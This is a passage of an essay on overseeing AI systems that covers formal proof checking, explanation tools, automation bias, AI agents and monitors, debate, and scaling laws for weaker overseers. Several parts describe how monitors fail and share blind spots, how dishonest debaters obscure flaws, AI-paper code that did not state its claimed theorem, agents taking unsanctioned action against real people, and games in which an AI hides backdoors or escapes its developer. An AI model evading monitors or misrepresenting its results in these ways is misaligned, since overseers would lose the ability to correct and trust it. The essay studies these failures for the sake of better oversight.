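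Finding the map was harder. The determinant is constant only if 1,299 coefficients vanish, and a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust, so Tao thought a brute-force search highly unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Mathematicians then worked out a geometric explanation, although Tao still had no fully satisfactory reason for one step. Robbins's researchers would do the same with eye colour, but the mathematicians knew before they began that the formula was right.

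Nobody could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that way. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026, and it settles a question about prime numbers open since 1859. It was found with Claude and runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, and computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

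The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof, and two of these programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that one independent checker processed the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Nobody had understood the proof at that point, according to *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), from the German site KIberblick.

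So people established that the result was right although they could not have found the proof and had not followed it, which makes premise 3 false for this task. The case also counts against the first half of Robbins's dilemma. Logicians wrote down long ago what makes a step in a proof acceptable, and programmers put those rules into software, but nobody can work out from them where to look for a proof.

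A program can establish that 17 million lines prove a certain statement in Lean, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In this case they could be confident, because Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before the proof existed, and experts had vetted it. As KIberblick pointed out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.

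In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

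People also have to trust the checker. Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, a kind of flaw that can make a checker accept a false proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right, but the authority is unusually good because anyone with enough computing power can check the proof again with a different program.

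Few other tasks have a formal statement of what counts as success. No one has formally defined, for example, when a treatment is in a patient's interest. Even technical research can lack such a definition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the results of automated AI research may become harder for people to understand, for instance because they use novel mathematics. A proof that a new training method meets its specification would be useful, but it would not show that the specification was what people wanted.

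### When the answer becomes known

Outside mathematics, oversight depends heavily on when people can find out whether a result was right. Robbins's 2025 paper divides AI outputs into those that people can verify independently and those they cannot. A finer division, by when a check is possible, is more useful to an overseer.

| When people can check | Example | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
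| At once | A counterexample in algebra | Reject a wrong result before anyone uses it |
| Later | A mole that software calls cancerous | Wait for the biopsy before major surgery |
| Only in aggregate | A 10% risk of a heart attack within ten years | Compare predicted and actual rates over many patients |
| Never | The best candidate for a job | Question the criteria, since no outcome settles the matter |

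The same system can belong in more than one row. Robbins sees no ethical need to explain why software called a mole cancerous, because a biopsy will show whether it is. But doctors do not usually remove moles that the software has called harmless. If one of those is cancerous, the patient may not find out until the cancer has spread. Biopsies would therefore show fairly well how often the software raises false alarms, but would reveal almost none of the cancers it missed.

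Risk predictions are harder to check because a single outcome is weak evidence. If a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack within ten years has one, the prediction may still have been good. Among 1,000 patients with that risk, about 100 should have a heart attack, and chance alone would seldom take the number below 80 or above 120, so 150 heart attacks would show that the model was underestimating the risk. The hospital would have to wait ten years to count them, and by then it would probably be using another model. It can test the model on old records instead, but it must then assume that today's patients resemble those of ten years ago.

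Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check whether the prediction was accurate. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients each have a 30% risk of a heart attack, doctors give them all a drug, and 15% have a heart attack. The drug may have halved the risk, or the model may have predicted twice the true risk and the drug did nothing. The treated patients' records are consistent with both explanations. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

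The bank could find out by lending to a small random share of the applicants its model rejects and counting the defaults. This would cost money but harm few people. But a hospital could not withhold a treatment it knows to be effective just to test a prediction. Even where such an experiment is possible, it can only check predictions across a group, because nobody can see both what happened to a patient who took a drug and what would have happened to that patient without it.

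Choosing a job candidate is different, since more data would not settle who was best. Robbins points out that a new employee may do very well even though a better candidate was in the pool, and hiring committees can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. This problem is not specific to AI, because a committee cannot verify its own choice either. But committee members can ask one another why a given criterion should count, and they lose that opportunity when an opaque system makes the choice.

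### Explanations and readable models

Researchers have tried to supply the missing reasons with programs that analyse an opaque model from the outside. Two of the most popular, LIME and SHAP, score how much each input contributed to an output. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for the output among the inputs.

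Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20%. For one applicant, it estimates 30% from debts alone, 25% from income alone, and 45% from both. Adding the debts raises the estimate by 10 points if they come first and by 20 if they come after the income, so SHAP assigns them the average, 15 points. Income gets 10 by the same method. Together they account for the whole rise from 20% to 45%.

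These scores describe what the model responds to, and an officer could act on them if they revealed an obviously bad reason. Robbins doubts that they will reveal many. A bank would not give its model the applicant's race, but the model might reconstruct it from a combination of innocent-looking facts that nobody knows to be a proxy. Robbins compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody else speaks, whose quality nobody can judge. In one experiment he cites, people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning classified cases, some with SHAP explanations and some without. The explanations confused them, and they did no better. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reports a related criticism, that such tools merely rationalise a decision after the fact.

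The philosophers Durán and Jongsma go further, arguing that people can't know an explanation is faithful to the model unless they understand how the explaining tool works, so the opacity has only moved from the model to the tool. Buijsman, who sets out their argument at length, does not think this follows. One kind of explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, such as €2,000 less debt. Anyone can test that claim by making the change and running the model again.

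I think Buijsman wins this exchange but not by much.

 

Such an explanation is accurate, but it covers only a small part of what the model does. A heatmap, which highlights the areas of an image that mattered most, has the same weakness. A radiologist can tell that something is wrong with the model if the heatmap highlights a hospital's label in the corner of a lung scan, but if it highlights the lung, the radiologist still does not know whether the model responded to a tumour, a shadow or a pattern that has no name. Language models can also write out their reasoning, though the text may not match how they reached the answer.

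The alternative is to build a model that people can read. Robbins gives a simple example for loans, which approves anyone who earns more than €5,000 a month, or more than €3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone else. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in a 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a person's age or criminal record.

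If that is true of a given task, premise 1 fails for it, since nobody needs the opaque model. In 2019 Robbins treated the conflict between explainability and power as widely acknowledged. By 2026 Buijsman considered it unclear how strict this trade-off is, because empirical studies had failed to find a clear one. The four studies he cites appeared between 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems, and readable models could still be worse at some tasks. A hospital can check this for its own task by training both kinds of model on the same cases and comparing how many cancers each one misses.

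For REDMOD, even a readable model might not help much. Developers could perhaps replace its scoring method with a short formula, but the formula would still add up measurements of texture that a radiologist cannot see. The radiologist could easily follow the arithmetic and still have no better idea of whether this patient has cancer.

### Trusting a good record

Perhaps people do not need to understand a system with a good enough record. Durán and Jongsma defend a version of this view that they call computational reliabilism. As Buijsman reports it, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends even if nobody can say how the system arrived at it. Reliability here depends not only on test scores but also on how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and on what experts know about the subject. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs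 of their faces might do well on a test, but it would not qualify, because facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Medicine has long worked in a similar way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, as the philosopher Alex London points out in a passage Buijsman quotes. Buijsman objects that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision, and that doctors can say why they chose it, ideally by pointing to clinical trials. But a trial is itself a record of success, and a hospital with good trial results for REDMOD could give the same kind of reason for following up its flags.

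Human experts are also not as transparent as the comparison suggests. Peters (2024) notes in *Living with Uncertainty* that irrelevant features can influence scientists' classifications without their knowledge, and that people can still have good grounds for trusting scientists. Ferreira adds that patients follow medical advice they could not evaluate without years of training. He thinks people can judge a process that nobody can follow only by whether it achieves what they use it for. He grants that the cases differ, since a patient can at least ask a doctor for reasons.

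Trust based on a track record still depends on checking, however, because people have to check results to build the record. They can do this if they learn the right answers immediately, later or in aggregate. But they may never learn who was the best candidate for a job, for example, and without a record they cannot apply Ferreira's test.

Even an excellent record measures only a system's average performance, so it can't show an overseer whether the system is right in a particular case. REDMOD's record might justify a follow-up test for everyone with a flag, but a radiologist can't use it to pick out the few flags that are right.

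The system's accuracy on its own may also differ from the accuracy of the people using it. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argued that it could do no harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it missed would have been no better off without it. But a footnote in the same paper raises the worry that operators might stop suspecting cardiac arrest whenever the software stayed silent, and so miss cases they would once have caught. Buijsman objects more generally to relying on accuracy alone, because people usually decide how to act on a system's output, and they may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

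Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems roles in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the system. REDMOD could have such a role. Its flag would prompt an ultrasound and a tissue sample, and the surgeon would operate because of what the sample showed, which could be explained to the patient. The decision to order the ultrasound would still rest on a flag that nobody could explain, but an unnecessary ultrasound does far less harm than an unnecessary operation. A bank has no comparable test to run before it rejects a loan. Its staff could use the model's score as a prompt to look again, but they would have to base their decision on facts they could defend to the applicant, and they would lose whatever accuracy came from patterns they could not put into words.

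## Whether human checks improve systems that outperform people

An overseer who can override a system will fix some of its mistakes, but will also replace some of its correct decisions with wrong ones. As the system gets better, the overseer has fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to overturn a correct decision.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a system errs at rate *e*. An overseer corrects a share *d* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

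*e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f*

The first part counts the errors the overseer missed, and the second counts the errors the overseer introduced. Without review the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if:

*e·d > (1 − e)·f*

If a system gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong and an overseer corrects half of those errors, the review does more good than harm as long as the overseer wrongly changes fewer than 100 of the 800 correct decisions (12.5%). If the system gets only 20 decisions wrong, the same overseer corrects ten, and must wrongly change fewer than ten of the 980 correct decisions (about 1%) for the review to do more good than harm.

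The overseer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one in the first case, and more than 49 times as likely in the second. If the system makes one error in a thousand decisions, the overseer must be more than 999 times as likely. An overseer with only a vague sense that something is off won't meet that standard, but a passenger who can see that the car is braking for the full moon probably would.

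The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose software clears aircraft for take-off after maintenance, and an engineer checks its decisions. Grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay, but letting a faulty one fly may kill people. If letting a faulty aircraft fly is 20 times as bad as grounding a sound one, the engineer checking the 2% system can ground about 20% of sound aircraft and still do more good than harm.

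It also leaves out the reviewers' salaries and the value of what they learn about the system's faults. *d* and *f* can vary for the same person. An overseer who approves everything scores zero on both, so the results don't change, but everyone else has the impression that somebody is checking.

### Why reliable systems are harder to monitor

Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation describes four difficulties for people who monitor machines. They may be unable to follow what the machine does because it handles more information than they can, or handles it faster. Their attention lapses when almost nothing happens. Their attitude changes as they watch the machine succeed day after day and start to assume that it always will. Their skill also fades without practice, so a former expert may be rusty by the time they have to step in. Bainbridge said little about attitude, but later researchers have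 studied it at length in pilots, drivers and plant operators.

Capacity has little to do with reliability, because a trading program that is often wrong can be as hard to follow as one that is nearly always right. The other three difficulties get worse as the system improves. Someone who reviews 100 decisions a day will see 20 errors a day if the system errs 20% of the time, but only one every ten days if it errs 0.1% of the time. Overseers also have fair reason to trust the system more after each correct decision, and they stop practising the tasks it takes over.

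So *d* tends to fall just as the standard rises. If the overseer of the 2% system comes to correct only a fifth of its errors, the limit on spoiled decisions drops from 1% to 0.4%. A complacent overseer will probably override fewer correct decisions too, so complacency mainly makes the review useless and need not make the results worse than the system's own.

The best evidence that skill fades with AI use comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of those they did without AI. Other changes over those six months could explain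 some of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted. Patients examined with AI may still be better off overall, since AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial. The loss of skill matters when the AI is switched off or misses something.

### When the advice is wrong

Even experienced professionals are prone to automation bias. Sánchez reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% and 19.8% of the time, respectively.

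The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and spoiled 17.7% of the correct ones, so by the formula their review would improve on the suggestions only if more than 28% of them were wrong. Review by the inexperienced group would help only if more than half were wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions and the ratings affected no patients, so the exact thresholds do not carry over to a clinic. But no hospital would buy a system that was wrong 28% of the time and rely on its radiologists to correct it.

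In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

People can also miss a problem because an AI system didn't flag it. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that a hospital can't count on its staff to catch what the software misses.

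An obvious remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that they had been told was 96% accurate. But the researchers had set the AI's answers by hand. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and it was wrong in all of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, while the others had to commit to their own answer and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

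Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Forming their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help overall, and in the last ten cases people who did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who answered first gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed, and their unaided answers had not become worse during the experiment.

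In the first ten cases, the participants made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. The AI alone would have scored 90%, and the participants lowered that score. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers. In the middle 20 cases, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when participants were asked directly about changes in the system. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves first. The last ten cases are hard to interpret, because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. A doctor with a patient in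 the room would also have more information than a sound file provides.

Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors somewhat.

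### Compared with the better of the two

Whether human review looks successful depends on what it is compared with. A doctor with AI may do better than a doctor without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

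The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better, which is the case premise 1 describes.

In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, but adding human judgment improved on that in only one. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and reached 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. When sorting hotel reviews into real and fake, people alone were right 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor stated confidence levels from the AI made a significant difference.

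These experiments tested systems much weaker than today's. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, participants who received explanations but no feedback did 0.31 worse than the better of the human or AI working alone. Those who received both did 0.30 better, although that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

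None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference. Still, it is plausible that review is likely to work only where reviewers find out whether the system was right. A radiologist who gets the biopsy result a week later can learn which of the system's flags to trust, but someone who screens job applicants never learns who would have been best and could do it for years without getting better at spotting the system's mistakes.

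AI can diagnose patients much more accurately than doctors. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The gap was wider in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), where the company's diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Microsoft did not test whether physicians could oversee the system. But if both figures held for the same cases, a physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would discard at least 57% of its correct diagnoses.

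### Breast screening

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned each woman to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them find suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Sánchez adds that the AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

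The trial shows that AI improved radiologists' work. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved the AI's work.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* offers some evidence from Germany. An AI "safety net" alerted radiologists to suspicious images in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or nearly one in five. They also sent on 8,032 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, and found 20 cancers that it had missed, or about one in 400.

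An NHS study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), came closest to measuring both sides of the formula. It used old mammograms from 45,602 women and records of the cancers that doctors found over the following 39 months. An AI built by Google replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers arbitrated when the AI and the first reader disagreed, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed cases that both had marked for further tests.

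Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 65.4% of the women with cancer and 11.8% of the women without it. Arbitration reduced these figures to 49.2% and 3.2%, which meant about 3,860 fewer false recalls and 117 fewer detected cancers. The AI had correctly recalled 93 of the women whose cancers the arbitrators dismissed.

The arbitrators therefore cancelled about 33 false recalls for every cancer they dropped. This greatly reduced the total number of errors, but it did more harm than good if missing a cancer is more than about 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for tests. The count of 93 dropped cancers may overstate the harm. Ordinary screening had also missed 80 of them, and in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a recall might not have found the tumour.

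Still, arbitration removed most of the AI's gain in cancer detection. The companion study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same AI alone on a larger set of mammograms. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%, though the AI was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. In Warren and colleagues' study, the reader and AI together detected 49.2% after arbitration, only slightly more than the 48.0% for two human readers. Using the AI did save work, because ordinary readings fell by 46%, although arbitrations rose by 53%.

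### How agents wear down their overseers

A radiologist reviews one image at a time, while a person supervising an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents damages the abilities people need to do it.

An agent that asks permission for every step soon causes approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them. Even experienced developers may take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be present long before any particular failure gets past reviewers.

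Mitchell and colleagues also propose a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. They have not measured this effect, and much of their evidence about agents consists of developers' own accounts.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas the user has to authorise an agent's actions while a multi-step plan is still running. Berger and colleagues' findings suggest another reason for doubt, because people adapt best when they find out whether they were right. A developer who approves a bad change may not find out for months, if at all.

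Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. Some add friction, such as asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their minds. Others reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, by limiting what the agent may do without approval, grouping related actions into one review and leaving routine checks to software. Organisations can also monitor how well the review is working, and train people and have them regularly do the task without AI. They can schedule breaks and rotations, and design the job so that overseers gain nothing from approving.

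The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Recording one's own view first failed in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, although they note that it might still help doctors keep their skills. Breaks and rotations seem more likely to help, since they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

Planted errors may be the most useful of the proposals, because they measure *d* directly. Suppose a company slips 20 known mistakes into an agent's work, with safeguards so that none takes effect, and the overseer catches ten. The true catch rate is then probably between 30% and 70%, which is imprecise but far better than a guess. The company can't infer the catch rate from a fall in overrides, which could happen because the overseer is tired or because the agent has improved. Planted errors also give people something to find, which should help them stay attentive.

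But they provide no information about *f*. To estimate *f*, the company has to follow up the decisions that people overrode and see how many were right. It needs both numbers to know whether the review helps, or whether there is a case for removing it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate employees.

### Where people can still add something

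A check works best when the overseer can test a decision without repeating the work behind it. Sánchez suggests this is why AI has helped doctors find cancers and adenomas but not reach difficult diagnoses. A box drawn on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning to check as to produce. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A flag from REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, would be an exception, because the radiologist can look at the whole pancreas and still see nothing abnormal.

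People can also contribute evidence the system lacked. A doctor may know that the patient has just started a new drug, or a loan officer may know that a debt on the applicant's record is a clerical error. Such facts are much stronger evidence of a mistake than a general feeling that the system is wrong, because they are far more likely to turn up when the system is wrong than when it is right.

Choosing which decisions to review can help even when the overseer gets no better at judging them. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and ten of them fall among 50 cases that it marks as uncertain. The error rate in those 50 cases is 20%, so an overseer who corrects half the errors still reduces the total if they wrongly change fewer than 12.5% of the correct decisions. In the other 950 cases the limit is about 0.5%, so it may be better not to review them. The NHS arbitrators also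 had many errors to correct, because about 92% of the women whom the first reader or the AI flagged for recall had no cancer.

Dividing the work may be better than having a person check all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the average gain was too uncertain to rule out chance. They also found signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. A plausible reason is that an editor can improve a draft paragraph by paragraph, while a reviewer of a single answer can only keep or replace it.

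Someone who reviews cases one at a time can't easily notice a fault that only shows across many of them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who saw a false alarm could dismiss it and treat the patient correctly, but would have had to count alerts and outcomes across the hospital to discover how often the model was wrong.

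## Machines that monitor other machines

If people are too slow to monitor a system, or see too little of it at once, another machine can monitor it at full speed. For example, a simple program could have counted the Epic Sepsis Model's false alarms across hundreds of hospitals, which no doctor could have done. People would decide what counts as a problem and deal with whatever the machine flags.

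### Alarms, limits and AI monitors

The simplest monitor is a fixed limit with an alarm. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who has to notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Some limits also act automatically, as the one Knight Capital lacked would have done. Someone could have set that limit without foreseeing the fault. If an emergency calls for more actions than a person can take in the time available, Bainbridge would have the machine take some and a highly practised operator take the rest.

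A fixed limit catches only behaviour that someone can write down as a rule. An AI agent can do damage through a series of commands that the rules allow individually, so developers now have a second AI model monitor what the first one does. When the monitor detects worrying behaviour, it triggers either an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally.

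Limiting what AI agents can access and monitoring what they do can each make up for gaps in the other. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests. By October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened limits on the agents' internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. The limits still protect people if the monitor misses something, and the monitor can catch misuse of the remaining access.

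The people who review what a monitor flags still work at human speed. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day, it would send reviewers nine real problems and about 1,000 false alarms. At three minutes each, checking them would take about 50 hours. With more than 100 false alarms for every real problem, reviewers would be likely to stop paying attention.

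If an action could cause harm within a second, the monitor has to block it first and leave the review for later. Blocking first works for an AI agent about to delete a live system, but not for a warship under attack, where wrongly blocking an interceptor could get the ship sunk.

### Helping a weaker judge

Alarms and monitors help with speed, but they don't help a radiologist judge whether to believe a REDMOD flag. Research on overseeing complex AI is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. In a test of the most basic method, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering questions. They did substantially better than they did unaided, and also better than the assistant alone.

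A more ambitious method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Suppose the question is whether a 500-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One model answers yes, and the other quotes a clause on page 312 that forbids it. The judge would not have had time to find the clause but can easily read it.

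Debate tries to use the models' growing ability to help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but also become better critics. A capable critic may therefore find the flaw in an answer that the judge would have accepted without help.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as this judge. In the experiments it reviews, consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would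 have had a reason to bring up.

Debate only helps if the models can narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. Two models arguing about a REDMOD flag might agree that the answer depends on one measurement of the tissue's texture, which the radiologist could not check. A dishonest debater could also hide a flaw in an argument so long that the opponent cannot find it. Theorists have proved that some forms of debate work under stated assumptions, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites an analysis of when they still work despite such "obfuscated arguments".

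### Who notices when the monitor fails?

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm fails, and the same question applies to every monitor. A second alarm could monitor the first, but then something has to check the second. The chain ends either with a machine that nobody checks or with a person who faces the original problem. Better displays do not solve this problem. Engineers could show operators the values that a process ought to have, but Bainbridge observed that a computer able to calculate those values could also do the monitoring, and the operator would then have to check that computer.

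A monitor can be much simpler than the system it monitors. An engineer can read a ten-line rule that limits a trading program's losses, and test it in an afternoon, even if nobody understands how the program picks its trades. The chain of monitors then ends with something people understand. But a simple rule detects only simple failures, and a monitor capable of judging an agent's plans is usually another opaque model. Formal proof is an unusually good case because a small program can check an enormous proof.

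Another reply is that an imperfect monitor can still be useful if it fails on different cases from the system or from other monitors. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if they fail independently, because the second misses a tenth of what got past the first. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss 10%.

The errors missed by two real checks are likely to overlap partly, rather than be fully independent or identical. For example, suppose each check misses 10% of all errors. If 5% of all errors are of a kind that neither check can recognise, and the checks fail independently on the rest, together they miss about 5.3%. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would never bring that figure below 5%.

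The independence of the checks therefore matters more than their number. Bainbridge mentioned a suggestion to wire the displays for a plant's most important readings directly to the instruments and use the computer only for detail, so that operators would still have the main readings if the computer failed. AI developers often do nearly the opposite. They often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, and two models with similar training may well share blind spots. Using another company's model might help, although it may have learned from much of the same text.

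A monitor can be less capable than the system it watches, as long as developers can build the monitor before they can build a system able to evade it. This is plausible where spotting a bad action takes less skill than disguising one, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### Tests of weaker overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They rated every model in both roles and examined how those ratings related to its general ability. They measured general ability with Elo scores, a rating system from chess, from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point lead means voters are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about ten times out of eleven.

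They then estimated how well people could oversee a model 400 points above the strongest one they trust. The trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. But each step covers a smaller gap, so a chain can still work better than having the trusted model check the final one directly. The estimates below use the best number of steps for each game.

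| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a simulated story | 9.4% |

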